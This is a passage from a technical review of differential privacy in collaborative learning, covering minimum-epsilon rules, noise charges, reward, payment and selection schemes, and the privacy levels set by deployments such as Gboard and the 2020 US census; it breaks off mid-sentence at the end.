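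People may differ in how much they care about privacy. As long as their privacy costs differ by less than a factor of m, the recommended minimum precision is the same as if everyone were as concerned as the most concerned person. With this minimum in place, adding someone can make the estimate worse. That never happens when people choose their precision freely, even if the newcomer is more cautious than everyone else and the others respond by adding a little more noise. Suppose m = 2 and one person with c = 1.9 joins 49 people with c = 1. The minimum that keeps everyone in falls, and the squared error rises from 0.27 to 0.33, so the analyst would get a better estimate by excluding the newcomer.

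In a variant of the game, people first decide whether to take part, then see who else has joined before choosing their precision. If someone drops out, the others may send more precise data to make up for it, which makes dropping out more attractive. Setting a minimum precision at least as high as the level N − 1 people would choose freely removes this incentive.

The rule is weak in large groups because people who drop out still benefit from the published estimate. A consortium can make a minimum ε much more effective by refusing to share its joint model with outsiders. In the five-hospital example, a hospital would then get a utility of −2.7 if it joined at ε = 0.93 and −5 if it trained alone, so it would accept that ε as a condition of joining.

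It would accept anything up to almost ε = 2, although the noise formula is only a rough guide at that level. A minimum ε can correct excessive noise, but a coordinator that cares only about accuracy could therefore set it well above the level that is best for the hospitals, leaving them with privacy guarantees that are too weak.

### Noise that the server cannot check

A minimum precision can be enforced only if someone can tell how much noise a holder added. When holders add noise locally, the server sees only the noisy update and can't easily tell noise from unusual data. Ioannidis and Loiseau assume that the analyst knows everyone's noise and leave open whether any method could make people report it truthfully.

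Hong and Duan propose a payment scheme for federated learning that discourages excess noise. The server charges each holder in proportion to the squared distance between its update and the average of all updates. The average is noisy but still a useful benchmark. With N holders, the expected squared distance equals the holder's own noise variance times ((N − 1)/N)², plus a part that depends only on the others' noise. In a group of five, 64 percent of any extra noise variance is added to the expected squared distance, so a holder that adds more noise pays more on average, even though nobody measures the noise directly. The server then refunds everyone a fixed amount so that the payments balance on average.

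To set the right charge, the server also has to know how much each holder cares about privacy. If it doesn't know, it asks the holders and adds a reward designed to make truthful answers their best choice. Hong and Duan simulated 100 holders, each with 1,000 training images of handwritten digits and one of two levels of privacy concern. The charge lowered the holders' total cost, and did so most when the two levels were equally common.

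Hong and Duan's proof that selfish noise can be arbitrarily costly is plausible, but their cost formula doesn't support their claim that the charge achieves the lowest possible total cost. They assume that privacy cost rises in proportion to ε, while the information in an update rises with ε². One holder at ε = 1 therefore supplies as much information as 100 holders at ε = 0.1, at a tenth of the total privacy cost. This means the total cost is always lowest when the holder least concerned about privacy supplies all the information.

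The noise level they give for selfish holders has a related problem, because in a group of three or more identical holders, any one of them could lower its cost by switching to sending nothing. Their formula instead supports an equilibrium in which one holder contributes and the rest free-ride. In Chessa and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone sends something, because a very noisy contribution gives up almost no privacy.

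The calculation of the expected distance assumes that updates differ only because of noise, but with real data they would also differ because holders have different data. A hospital with unusual patients would send an update far from the average and be penalized for it even if it added no noise. Such a hospital may have the data the joint model needs most.

### When a weaker guarantee buys no accuracy

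When a trusted party adds the noise, a weaker guarantee from one holder does not always make the joint result more accurate, as it did in the cases so far. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023), in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, study a server that averages one number from each person, where each person may demand a different epsilon. If 1,000 people demand ε = 0.1 and all the others would accept ε = 0.5 or higher, or even no privacy at all, the server can give the others ε = 0.18 without losing accuracy. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this effect saturation.

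It arises from the way the server uses weaker guarantees. The server computes a weighted average and adds a single random draw to it. If every number lies in a range of width 1, changing one person's number moves the average by at most that person's weight. The person's epsilon is therefore

ε = the person's weight / the scale of the noise

If some people accept a larger epsilon, the server can give them more weight and add less noise overall. But the average then depends more heavily on those people, which increases the sampling error. Past a certain point, the extra sampling error outweighs the reduction in noise. If M people demand a strict level ε₁ and everyone else is more relaxed, that point is

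ε₁ + 8 / (M × ε₁)

| People who demand ε = 0.1 | Epsilon past which relaxing the others' guarantee doesn't help |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.108 |

Suppose 1,000 relaxed people join the 1,000 strict ones. Under the formula for worst-case squared error, giving everyone ε = 0.1 makes the error about 9 percent higher than giving the relaxed group 0.18. Giving the relaxed group 0.5, with weights in proportion to epsilon, makes it about 16 percent higher than at 0.18, so the relaxed people would have less privacy and a worse estimate.

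Weighting people in proportion to their ε can do far more damage than this. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of 999 people who demand ε = 0.1 and one person who demands no privacy. Proportional weights would make the server use only that one person's number.

The result also applies to hospitals if a trusted party adds the noise, each patient contributes one record, and the hospitals serve the same population. A large hospital that requires strong privacy can then remove the accuracy benefit of weak guarantees for the whole project. If a hospital with 10,000 records insists on ε = 0.1, raising ε above 0.108 for the others does not improve accuracy. If the strict hospital has only 100 records, raising ε for the others improves accuracy up to ε = 0.9.

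Letting people choose their own privacy guarantees can still help despite saturation. In a simulation with 1,000 people whose epsilons ranged from about 0.02 to 7.4, the best weighted average had about 1/67 of the squared error produced by giving everyone the strictest level. Separate choices keep a few very strict demands from ruining the estimate, and saturation limits how much privacy people with looser requirements need to give up.

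### Where saturation fails

The exact threshold applies only to weighted averages with a single noise term. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that no other method can beat theirs by more than a constant factor, but the constant in the proof is above 200,000. Their simulations suggest the real gap is far smaller, though a different method might still gain something from a weaker guarantee past the threshold.

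The threshold is also of little use when few people are strict about privacy. With ten people at ε = 0.1, the threshold is 8.1, so the others could still improve the estimate by accepting guarantees that protect them very little. Small consortia that protect each holder's whole contribution have a similar problem, because they have only a handful of participants.

Local noise has no such threshold. Every message contains its own noise, so a weaker guarantee always makes that message more informative, although the gain shrinks once sampling error dominates. However, when all 1,000 simulated people had epsilons between about 0.05 and 0.14, the squared error with local noise was roughly 900 times that of the trusted party's best average.

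Saturation also assumes that a person's epsilon is unrelated to their data. In a salary survey, people with very high or very low salaries may ask for more protection. The people who ask for less protection then no longer represent the rest, and giving their data more weight biases the result. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2024), in *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated*, consider a group in which half demand no protection and half demand almost perfect protection. If the demands are unrelated to the data, the error shrinks as the group grows. If the demands can depend on the data in any way, the error can stay large however many people take part.

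Such a link also weakens the guarantee. The usual definition for individual epsilons compares datasets in which one person's record changes but their privacy demand stays the same. If people with extreme body weights tend to demand more privacy, a result that reveals someone's demand also reveals something about their weight. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, propose a definition that hides whether a person is in the data at all, treating their record and demand together. They give methods for averages, frequencies and linear regression that satisfy it without knowing how data and demands are related, and describe this as a first step. Other recent work still assumes no link, including *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies individual epsilons under local noise.

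Researchers have begun to extend individual epsilons from averages to trained models, but only simple ones. *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (2024) trains a linear model with a separate guarantee for each person. Its method was clearly more accurate than a standard private method that gave everyone the strictest guarantee. However, Chaudhuri and Courtade point out that the paper's weighting resembles proportional weighting and can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible method.

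Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open the case where each holder contributes several numbers, and a gradient can contain millions. A project that trains a neural network therefore can't use the formula to tell members with looser privacy requirements how much protection they can have without making the result less accurate.

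## Can rewards or selection change the level holders choose?

A minimum epsilon can drive cautious holders away, and a charge on excess noise works only if the server knows how much each holder cares about privacy. A project can instead let each holder set its own epsilon and base the reward on that choice. The reward can be a more accurate model, continued access to the model, money, or a larger role in training.

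### A better model for a weaker guarantee

In ordinary federated learning, every holder receives the same joint model, no matter how much noise that holder adds. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which a mediator gives each holder a different model, with better models going to holders that contribute more information.

Each holder first condenses its records into a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains everything the model could learn from them. For a linear regression, it consists of sums of the squares and products of the variables. The holder picks its own epsilon, adds Gaussian noise to the summary, and sends it to the mediator along with the number of records and the size of the noise. The mediator uses only the noisy summaries in its later calculations, so the holders lose no further privacy.

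The mediator then values a set of summaries by how far they shift its prior belief, a probability distribution over possible models before any data arrive. It measures the shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and updated distributions. Sim and colleagues chose this measure over accuracy on a shared test set because competing firms might disagree about what the test set should contain, and would have to give up data to build it.

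Stronger privacy lowers this value on average, because a noisier summary is equivalent to a less noisy one with random noise added, and random noise can't add information about the model. A lucky draw can still make a noisy summary look more valuable than it is. The mediator also has to allow for the noise when it updates its belief. When Sim and colleagues skipped this step, large noise looked like surprising data, and a holder with a very strong privacy guarantee received the highest valuation and almost the best model.

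To divide the rewards, the mediator uses Shapley values, a method from game theory. A holder's Shapley value, φ, is the average amount by which it raises the value of the group, taken over every order in which the holders could join. If v is the value of all the summaries together, holder i's target reward is

r_i = v × (φ_i / largest φ)^ρ

The holder with the largest Shapley value gets the full joint model. The mediator chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1. Rewards are closely tied to contributions when ρ is near 1, and everyone gets almost the same model when it is near 0. If ρ is small enough, each holder's reward is worth at least as much as a model built from its own noisy summary.

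Finally, the mediator weakens the joint model to match each holder's target. It multiplies the summaries and record counts by a factor between 0 and 1, as if the holders had supplied fewer records. A factor of 0 returns the prior belief and a factor of 1 returns the full joint model. Each holder receives random samples from its weakened distribution. Sim and colleagues call this tempering. In their tests, tempering gave more accurate models than adding extra noise to reach the same target.

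### What the scheme does to three hospitals

The running example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose three hospitals with 100 records each want to estimate an average, and their prior belief about it has a standard deviation of 5. Two of them use ε = 1. The third is more cautious and considers a smaller epsilon. For an average, the expected value of a set of messages is

½ × ln(1 + 25 × their combined reliability)

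At ε = 0.2, the cautious hospital's message is worth 0.41 alone, the other two are worth 1.69 together, and all three are worth 1.71. The Shapley values are 0.16 for the cautious hospital and 0.78 for each of the others. With ρ = 0.2, the setting in Sim and colleagues' experiments, the cautious hospital gets a model worth 1.24 out of a possible 1.71.

The next table translates these rewards into uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the cautious hospital's final belief about the average.

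| Its epsilon | Everyone gets the same model | Rewards by contribution | Alone, with the same noise | Alone, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 3.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 4.34 | 0.98 |

If everyone gets the same model, the cautious hospital loses very little by lowering ε from 1 to 0.1, but under the reward scheme its uncertainty more than doubles.

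Sim and colleagues don't model how much holders care about privacy, so their study doesn't predict which ε a holder would choose. The utility formula from the earlier examples gives a rough estimate if the squared uncertainty is used as the error. With an accuracy weight of 5, the cautious hospital chooses ε ≈ 0.7 when everyone gets the same model, but under the reward scheme it does best by matching the others at ε = 1.

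If the hospital's accuracy weight is only 1, its best choice under equal sharing is to send pure noise and still receive the joint model. The reward scheme ends this free-riding, but the hospital would then leave rather than contribute, because even its best choice within the scheme, ε ≈ 0.6, is worse for it than training alone without noise.

A holder's reward also depends on what the other holders do. Suppose the third hospital drops its protection entirely. The full joint model improves, but the other two hospitals now rank below the top contributor. Their models hardly change with ρ = 0.2, but with ρ = 1 the models' uncertainty rises from 0.76 to 1.14, which gives the two hospitals a reason to weaken their own guarantees too.

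A hospital might get around the penalty by averaging its samples. When the prior has little weight, tempering widens the spread of the samples but barely moves their centre, so the cautious hospital in this example could recover most of the accuracy that the mediator meant to withhold. Sim and colleagues score models partly on their confidence, so their tests would not reveal this.

### The experiments and their limits

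Sim and colleagues tested the scheme with three holders on three datasets. In the first, which was artificial, the holders had 100, 200 and 400 records. The other two datasets contained 6,581 records of Californian house prices and 614 records of patients tested for diabetes, each split 20, 30 and 50 percent among the holders. The second holder varied its epsilon from 0.004 to 12.5, while the others stayed at 0.2.

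These figures use the Rényi scale, on which the same noise has a much smaller epsilon. With δ = 0.00001, a standard conversion gives these ordinary values:

| Epsilon in the experiments | Ordinary epsilon, approximately |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 12.5 | 23 |

Sim and colleagues estimated the sensitivity from the data, so the real guarantees may be somewhat weaker than these.

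On all three datasets, the second holder's reward rose as its privacy guarantee weakened. This holder went from being the least valuable of the three under the strongest guarantee to the most valuable under the weakest, where it received the full joint model even though the third holder had more data.

The holder's reward model also predicted new cases better at weaker guarantees. As the holder's privacy got stronger, this model got worse much more slowly than the one it could build from its own noisy summary. Joining therefore helped a cautious holder most, at least compared with training alone under the same noise. The gain looked small at weak guarantees because the other two holders were adding a lot of noise. It grew when those two weakened their guarantees from 0.2 to 2 (about 8 on the ordinary scale).

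With an epsilon of 1 on the Rényi scale (about 5 on the ordinary one), noise still made the three holders' combined summaries 26 to 41 percent less informative, depending on the dataset.

The scheme works only for models that have such summaries, including linear regression and, approximately, logistic regression. A neural network qualifies only if the holders retrain just its last layer, as in the housing test, where Sim and colleagues trained the rest of the network on public data. Exact Shapley values also require the mediator to value every subgroup of holders. Five holders can form 32 subgroups and 20 holders can form more than a million, so larger projects need approximations.

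The mediator assumes that the submitted record counts, summaries and noise levels are true. Sim and colleagues argue that holders have little reason to cheat, because a false summary also worsens the model they get back, and that contracts and trusted data platforms can enforce honesty.

The promise that joining is worthwhile is based only on comparing the reward with a model built from the holder's own noisy data. This comparison is fair for a hospital that would add noise anyway, for instance to stop its own doctors from learning about individual patients from the model. But in the three-hospital example, a hospital that could train alone without noise should join only if it uses an epsilon of about 0.5 or more.

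Sim and colleagues considered letting each holder combine the others' weakened summaries with its own clean data, which would guarantee each holder a benefit. They rejected the idea because it would encourage free-riding.

### Tokens for access to the model

In the token scheme of Pagoti and colleagues, holders earn tokens for adding less noise and need those tokens to buy each new version of the joint model. A holder that adds too much noise can't afford the next version.

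Two rules stop holders from saving up tokens. Tokens expire after a fixed number of rounds, and a holder may not train from a model older than that. Suppose a new version of the model costs 10 tokens, tokens last one round, and an update at ε = 15 earns exactly 10. A holder that uses ε = 14 earns too few tokens and drops out. A holder that uses ε = 16 loses more privacy but gets the same model, provided its own noise has little effect on the joint model. Every holder that stays therefore chooses ε = 15, however much it cares about privacy.

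The server can set this threshold without knowing anyone's privacy costs, which is an advantage over the charge on excess noise. But it can't set the threshold as high as it likes. Each round improves the model by less than the one before, while the privacy cost per round stays the same. A holder stops contributing once

value of the next model − value of the current model < privacy cost of one round

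Holders lose interest sooner when the threshold is higher. In the simulation with ten holders, cooperation collapsed at round 28 with a threshold of ε = 20. Splitting the holders into two groups that took turns kept it going for all 50 rounds, because each holder's next model contained two rounds of improvement. With a threshold of ε = 25, holders lost interest at round 18 without taking turns and at round 32 with it.

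These epsilons apply to each round separately. Under the simplest accounting rule, 50 rounds at ε = 15 add up to 750. A single round at ε = 15 already allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 3.3 million. Pagoti and colleagues set the holders' costs by hand, so the simulation is no evidence that real holders would accept such levels.

### Buying epsilon with money

Money can reward people who have no use for the model. Economists and computer scientists have studied such payments since at least 2011, when Ghosh and Roth published *Selling Privacy at Auction*. In their model, a buyer wants a statistic, such as the number of people with a certain disease, and a privacy loss of ε costs a person c × ε. The privacy sensitivity c varies between people, and only the person concerned knows its value.

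For a given accuracy, the buyer needs data from a certain number of people at a certain epsilon. Ghosh and Roth showed that buying this data is like buying identical goods from many sellers. The buyer chooses the people who ask the least and pays each the lowest price asked by anyone it turned away. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a person's own price determines only whether they sell, not how much they receive.

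The purchase leaves out the people who value privacy most. If people with the disease ask for more money, they are missing from the data, and the estimate of its prevalence is too low. Asking prices also reveal private information, and Ghosh and Roth proved that, in general, no scheme can both get everyone to participate willingly and compensate them for that disclosure.

*Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a buyer who can purchase a different epsilon from each person. It derives which levels to buy and at what price so that people truthfully report how sensitive they are about privacy. The analysis covers both central and local noise.

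Because sensitivities are private, a server has to pay holders more than their true costs. Suppose sensitivity c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the server wants ε = 1 from everyone with c up to 0.5. It has to pay each of them 0.5, because holders with lower costs could claim that their c is 0.5. The average true cost among those paid is 0.25, so the server pays twice as much as it would if it knew everyone's sensitivity.

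A project could also pay each holder the Shapley value of its raw data multiplied by a factor that rises with epsilon. Sim and colleagues point out that this method requires the mediator to have the raw data and ignores how a holder's noise reduces its contribution to the group. Paying in proportion to epsilon alone would give a holder with 100 records as much as one with 10,000 if both chose the same epsilon.

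### Paying some holders and leaving out others

*JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) combines payments with selection for federated learning. A server that pays everyone has to compensate even the most privacy-sensitive holders, who charge the most for the noisiest updates. In *JSAM*, holders report their privacy sensitivities, and the server then decides how often to select each one, which epsilon to buy and how much to pay. It trades off the error from noise, the payments, and the bias from selecting some holders more often than others.

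The best plan has a simple structure if all holders have equally large datasets. The server ranks them by sensitivity, adjusted for the extra payment that keeps them honest. It selects the least sensitive holder most often and those in the middle equally often. Above a threshold it never selects anyone. For the holders it does select, the epsilon it buys is proportional to

(selection probability)^(2/3) / (adjusted sensitivity)^(1/3)

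A holder that is eight times as sensitive as another, but equally likely to be selected, keeps half the epsilon and receives more money in total.

Xu and colleagues tested the plan with 100 simulated holders, drawing their sensitivities at random between 0 and 1. The server selected 27 holders with a budget of 1.32 and 41 with a budget of 3.45. At small budgets, the plan was up to 15 percent more accurate than selecting everyone equally. A simpler rule that always used the 50 or 75 cheapest holders also beat equal selection, by up to 12 percent, so much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the most expensive ones.

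The formulas also imply that the plan trains the joint model mostly on one holder's data. With 27 of 100 holders selected, the selection probabilities add up to 1 only if the least sensitive holder gets about 74 percent of the places in training. If sensitivities are evenly spaced, the server buys ε ≈ 7 from that holder and at most about 0.3 from any of the others.

The advantage disappears once the server can afford everyone. The next table shows accuracy at large budgets on the CIFAR-10 pictures.

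| Selection | Total payments | Accuracy, data spread evenly | Accuracy, each holder has one or two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JSAM* | 591 | 77.4% | 50.1% |
| Everyone equally | 591 | 77.5% | 48.6% |
| 75 cheapest holders | 471 | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| 50 cheapest holders | 341 | 75.4% | 48.8% |

With evenly spread data, the server could save 42 percent of the payments by ignoring half the holders, with a loss of about two percentage points. At the largest budget, the formula gives a holder of median sensitivity an epsilon of about 6. Payments can therefore persuade even fairly cautious holders to accept weak privacy guarantees, as long as their privacy cost rises only in proportion to epsilon.

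### Selecting by epsilon without payment

The same three researchers study unpaid selection in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*. Each holder reports its epsilon and dataset size. The server then calculates selection probabilities that balance the error from noise against the bias from uneven selection, and keeps them fixed throughout training. Holders with more data and weaker privacy guarantees are selected more often.

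Less frequent selection also lowers the noise a strict holder needs, because its privacy loss adds up over fewer rounds.

In tests with 100 holders, whose epsilons ranged from 0 to 1, the method gave much higher accuracy than selecting holders by dataset size or selecting those for whom the current model worked worst. Guessing would be about 10 percent accurate.

| Task | By epsilon and data size | By data size only | Where the model works worst |
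|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, data spread evenly | 68.7% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Handwritten digits, data sorted by class | 67.6% | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Clothing pictures, data spread evenly | 53.5% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Clothing pictures, data sorted by class | 48.9% | 10.7% | 20.4% |

All these models were still poor by normal standards, since *JSAM* reaches about 99 percent on the same digits with large payments. On CIFAR-10, the gain was about 10 points when 30 percent of holders had epsilons around 0.5 and the rest around 10. It fell to about 4 points when the two groups had epsilons of 2 and 8. Selection helps most when a few very strict holders would otherwise degrade the average.

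This method gives holders no reason to change their epsilon, because they fix it in advance and keep access to the joint model even if they are selected less often. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) uses selection as an incentive. The server offers a reward, and a holder's chance of selection is its privacy budget divided by the sum of everyone's. Holders can adjust their budgets in each round, but they can't see what the others choose, so they use an estimate of the average.

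Yuan and Wang measure privacy budgets on a scale that grows roughly with the square of the ordinary epsilon when guarantees are strong. In a large group, a holder that halves its epsilon therefore gets picked about a quarter as often.

The analysis compares the outcome of selfish choices with the best possible outcome for the group. Under random selection, a holder's chance of taking part doesn't depend on its privacy budget, and the loss from selfish choices grows without limit as the smallest allowed budget approaches zero. When the chance depends on the budget, the loss stays below a fixed bound. The result supports using budget-based selection to reduce excess noise, but like the other theories, it assumes a particular form for the privacy cost.

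### Does selection exclude sensitive data?

The two selection methods from 2026 treat holders with very strict privacy requirements differently. The method without payments gives every holder some chance of selection. The error from a holder's noise grows with the square of its selection probability, so including the holder at a low enough probability always reduces the bias by more than the noise adds to the error. In the method with payments, the server has to buy a usable epsilon before the holder's updates are worth anything, so even a small role is expensive and the most sensitive holders are excluded entirely.

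A holder's chance of selection can be positive but still very small. If the server minimised noise and ignored bias, and each step used a tenth of a holder's data, then under the formulas it would select a holder with ε = 1 about 14 times as often as an equally large one with ε = 0.1. The actual method selects holders more equally, to a degree that depends on how heavily the server weights noise.

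Selecting holders by epsilon can skew the joint model if those who want strict privacy also tend to have unusual data. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* gives the example of a person with a sensitive existing condition who chooses a strong guarantee, while a volunteer in a low-risk study accepts a weak one. Selection would then favour the volunteer, and the joint model would train mainly on people without the condition. A clinic for HIV or addiction may likewise have stricter rules than a general hospital and treat patients whom no other holder's data represents.

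The experiments can't show how serious this problem is. Both studies used random epsilons or sensitivities unrelated to the data, so leaving out strict holders did not systematically remove any particular kind of record. The bias penalty in both methods is also crude, because it measures how far the selection probabilities depart from equal treatment and gives a holder with unique data the same weight as one whose data resemble everyone else's. Xu and colleagues leave fairness in selection and pay to future work.

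A project could reduce the risk by setting a minimum selection probability for each kind of holder, or by checking the joint model's accuracy on the groups that strict holders serve. That check would need test data from those groups, which the strict holders may not want to share either.

### Who gives up privacy for a reward

Rewards for weaker guarantees raise an ethical objection. Holders who most need the money or a better model have the strongest reason to give up privacy, and may accept a level they would otherwise refuse. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that holders might sacrifice privacy for a better model, and that those with little data or strict privacy requirements would get a worse one.

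Their main reply is that each holder still chooses freely. In their view, some holders ask for more protection than they need out of caution, mistrust or convenience, and a visible penalty makes them pick the weakest guarantee they are content with. The scheme also lets a holder with a strict guarantee keep it without forcing it on everyone else, and leaves no holder worse off than it would be with a model built from its own noisy data. In Xu and colleagues' payment scheme, a holder's expected payment likewise covers at least its reported privacy cost.

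The reply is strongest for large organisations with lawyers and good alternatives, and weaker for individuals selling their own data. The sensitivity c in the payment models is the price at which someone agrees to sell, which depends on their income as well as on how much they value privacy. A scheme that buys from whoever accepts the lowest price may therefore buy mainly from poorer people.

It is also incomplete for hospitals, because the hospital chooses the epsilon and receives the better model, while its patients bear most of the privacy risk. A patient who would object may never learn that the hospital accepted a weaker privacy guarantee to get a more accurate model. Patients can benefit if the model improves their care, but those who have moved away or been cured bear the risk without that benefit.

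The choice is hardest for small hospitals. To earn the same reward as a large hospital, a small one has to give its patients a far weaker privacy guarantee, but small hospitals also tend to have the most to gain from accepting. In the running example, a hospital with 100 records needs an ε of about 1.8 to send as much information as a hospital with 1,000 records sends at ε = 0.1.

As safeguards, Sim and colleagues suggest that the mediator set a maximum epsilon or lower ρ so that rewards differ less. A cap at ε = 1 would protect the small hospital's patients, but the hospital could no longer match the larger one and would get a worse model. Lowering ρ would give it a better model, but as ρ approaches zero, everyone gets nearly the same model and the reason to choose a weaker guarantee disappears.

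## What privacy levels do real projects set, and what do weak ones still protect?

The reward schemes assume that each data holder picks its own epsilon. In the best-documented deployments, a company or government agency picks one value for everyone, and the people who supply the data can at most opt out. Published values therefore show how organisations weigh accuracy against privacy in practice, but not what the people supplying the data would choose.

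### Why the published numbers can't be compared directly

Four of the table's rows come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, where the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines records each project's epsilon and what it protects. The keyboard figure comes from *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024), and the census figure comes from the Census Bureau (2021). The last column is the sum of the epsilons for someone active throughout a 30-day month.

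| Use | Published epsilon | Delta | What one guarantee covers | Noise | Epsilon after 30 days, by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new words that people type | 16 | 0 | One person's data from one day | Local | 480 |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.67 | 0 | One person's data from six hours | Local | 201 |
| Wikimedia, page views since 2023 | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵ | One person's views on one day | Central | 22 |
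| LinkedIn, audience figures for marketers | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | One person's data, per month and per marketer | Central | 34.9 per marketer |
| Google keyboard, Portuguese in Brazil | 0.98 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Everything one phone adds to the training of the model | Central | 0.98 |
| US Census 2020, redistricting files | 19.61 | 10⁻¹⁰ | One person's answers | Central | 19.61 |

Microsoft's privacy guarantee looks much stronger than the Census Bureau's, but it is weaker after a month. Apple documents its guarantee for each report a device sends, and Desfontaines converted it to a daily one. Simply adding up epsilons over time overstates the total privacy loss, as it does in joint training. With tighter accounting, Wikimedia's epsilon for a month is about 4 instead of 22. But the total keeps growing with time, and a practitioner interviewed for *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment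 Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) warned that a daily guarantee will "eventually become vacuous" against someone who watches a user for long enough.

The epsilon reported for a given amount of noise depends on delta. Google's guarantee for Brazil is ε = 0.98 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and Desfontaines lists the same amount of noise as ε = 0.69 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The census figure of 19.61 is the sum of 17.14 for the file on people and 2.47 for the file on housing. For the same noise, accounting for both files together gives an epsilon of about 17 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 12 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

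The value of ε also depends on what an observer can see. To discover new words for its keyboard, Google has each phone add local noise at ε = 10 per word. For an outsider who sees only the combined result of many reports, the guarantee is ε = 0.32 per word. One person can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

Some published epsilons are misleading or wrong. Google researchers shared data on people's movements at ε = 0.66 without making clear that this protected only a single person's trips between two places in one week. They clarified this after other researchers pointed out that readers might think it covered all of a person's trips. A project on home energy use reported ε = 0.843, but Desfontaines found an error in its formula, and the correct value is 4.72.

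### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to correct words and suggest the next one. Phones train each model together, and Google adds the noise centrally. The privacy guarantee is holder-level because it covers everything contributed by a phone, whose owner is the data holder.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first model with a formal guarantee to February 2022. A year later, Google had trained more than twenty and required differential privacy for every new one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how the engineers set the noise:

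1. They run simulations on public data to find the largest amount of noise that still meets the accuracy target.
2. They increase the noise and the number of phones per round in proportion, which keeps accuracy roughly constant, until they reach the privacy target.
3. If they run out of phones before that, they add more noise anyway and accept a less accurate model.

The engineers start from accuracy, but in the end they give priority to a privacy target they chose themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that all their models have stronger privacy guarantees than the 2020 census.

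The final epsilon depends heavily on how many people type in a language. McMahan and colleagues compared an older way of generating the noise with a newer one on four models:

| Model | Phones available | Epsilon, older method | Epsilon, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 9.29 | 3.93 |
| Spanish in Spain | 4.2 million | 4.82 | 3.46 |
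| Portuguese in Portugal | 0.83 million | 11.27 | 8.19 |

Each round of training typically uses 6,500 phones. Portugal's phones have all taken part after 128 rounds and then have to take part again, which adds to their privacy loss. Brazil's would last about 2,500 rounds, longer than the whole training run. Portuguese users got a weaker guarantee because there are fewer of them, not because anyone judged their typing less sensitive. Small hospitals likewise get a weaker guarantee in a consortium where everyone uses the same noise.

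The newer method changed next-word prediction accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all four cases. Google could have used the improvement to reduce the noise and predict words better, but it mostly used it to strengthen the privacy guarantee.

Google made a similar choice in 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, present a training system in which phones upload encrypted data to protected hardware. The engineers fixed the privacy target before training and then calculated the noise from the number of uploads. They measure privacy loss with ρ (rho), which for Gaussian noise is

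ρ = ½ × (largest effect of one phone / standard deviation of the noise)²

The best English model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to epsilons of about 4.1 and 7.5. In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, people typed equally fast and corrected about as many words with both models.

These models are a favourable case because they have at most 10 million parameters and millions of contributors. Noise does little harm to their performance, so a company has little reason to weaken their privacy. In 2023, a US English model with ρ = 1.31 performed about as well as the noise-free model it replaced. Users picked its suggestions 0.39 percent less often, but its predictions were 0.11 percent more accurate.

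### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau provides the clearest evidence that demands for accuracy can raise epsilon, because it published the value before and after those demands. In April 2021, it released trial data with a total epsilon of 12.2. Data users wanted more accurate figures for towns and tribal areas, and for race and ethnicity. In June, a committee of senior officials raised the total to 19.61 for the files that states use to redraw electoral districts. The increase made the largest probability ratio that the guarantee allows about 1,650 times larger.

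Some users wanted nearly perfect figures for single blocks, but the bureau refused because that would have made it impossible to protect the residents. It cited the need for usable statistics, including for enforcing voting rights, and its legal duty of confidentiality.

Privacy concerns were the reason for adding this kind of noise. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, describe an attack that the Census Bureau ran on its own 2010 statistics, which it had protected by swapping some records. The bureau used the published tables to reconstruct records for all 308.7 million people, then matched them with commercial data and correctly re-identified 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

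Census respondents had little influence on the final privacy level. Data users who asked for accuracy commented on each trial release, but respondents must answer by law and can't withdraw if they find the guarantee too weak. A data holder that is free to leave might have got a different result.

The redistricting files, with a ρ of 2.63, were only one of six releases. The others have values of ρ between 2.5 and 19.8. If someone's answers went into all six, the values would add up to about 55, or an epsilon of roughly 100 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

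### How practitioners explain their choices

In 2016, Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people from seven organisations, which were all the users of differential privacy they knew of. Three were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. The organisations had chosen epsilon in four ways:

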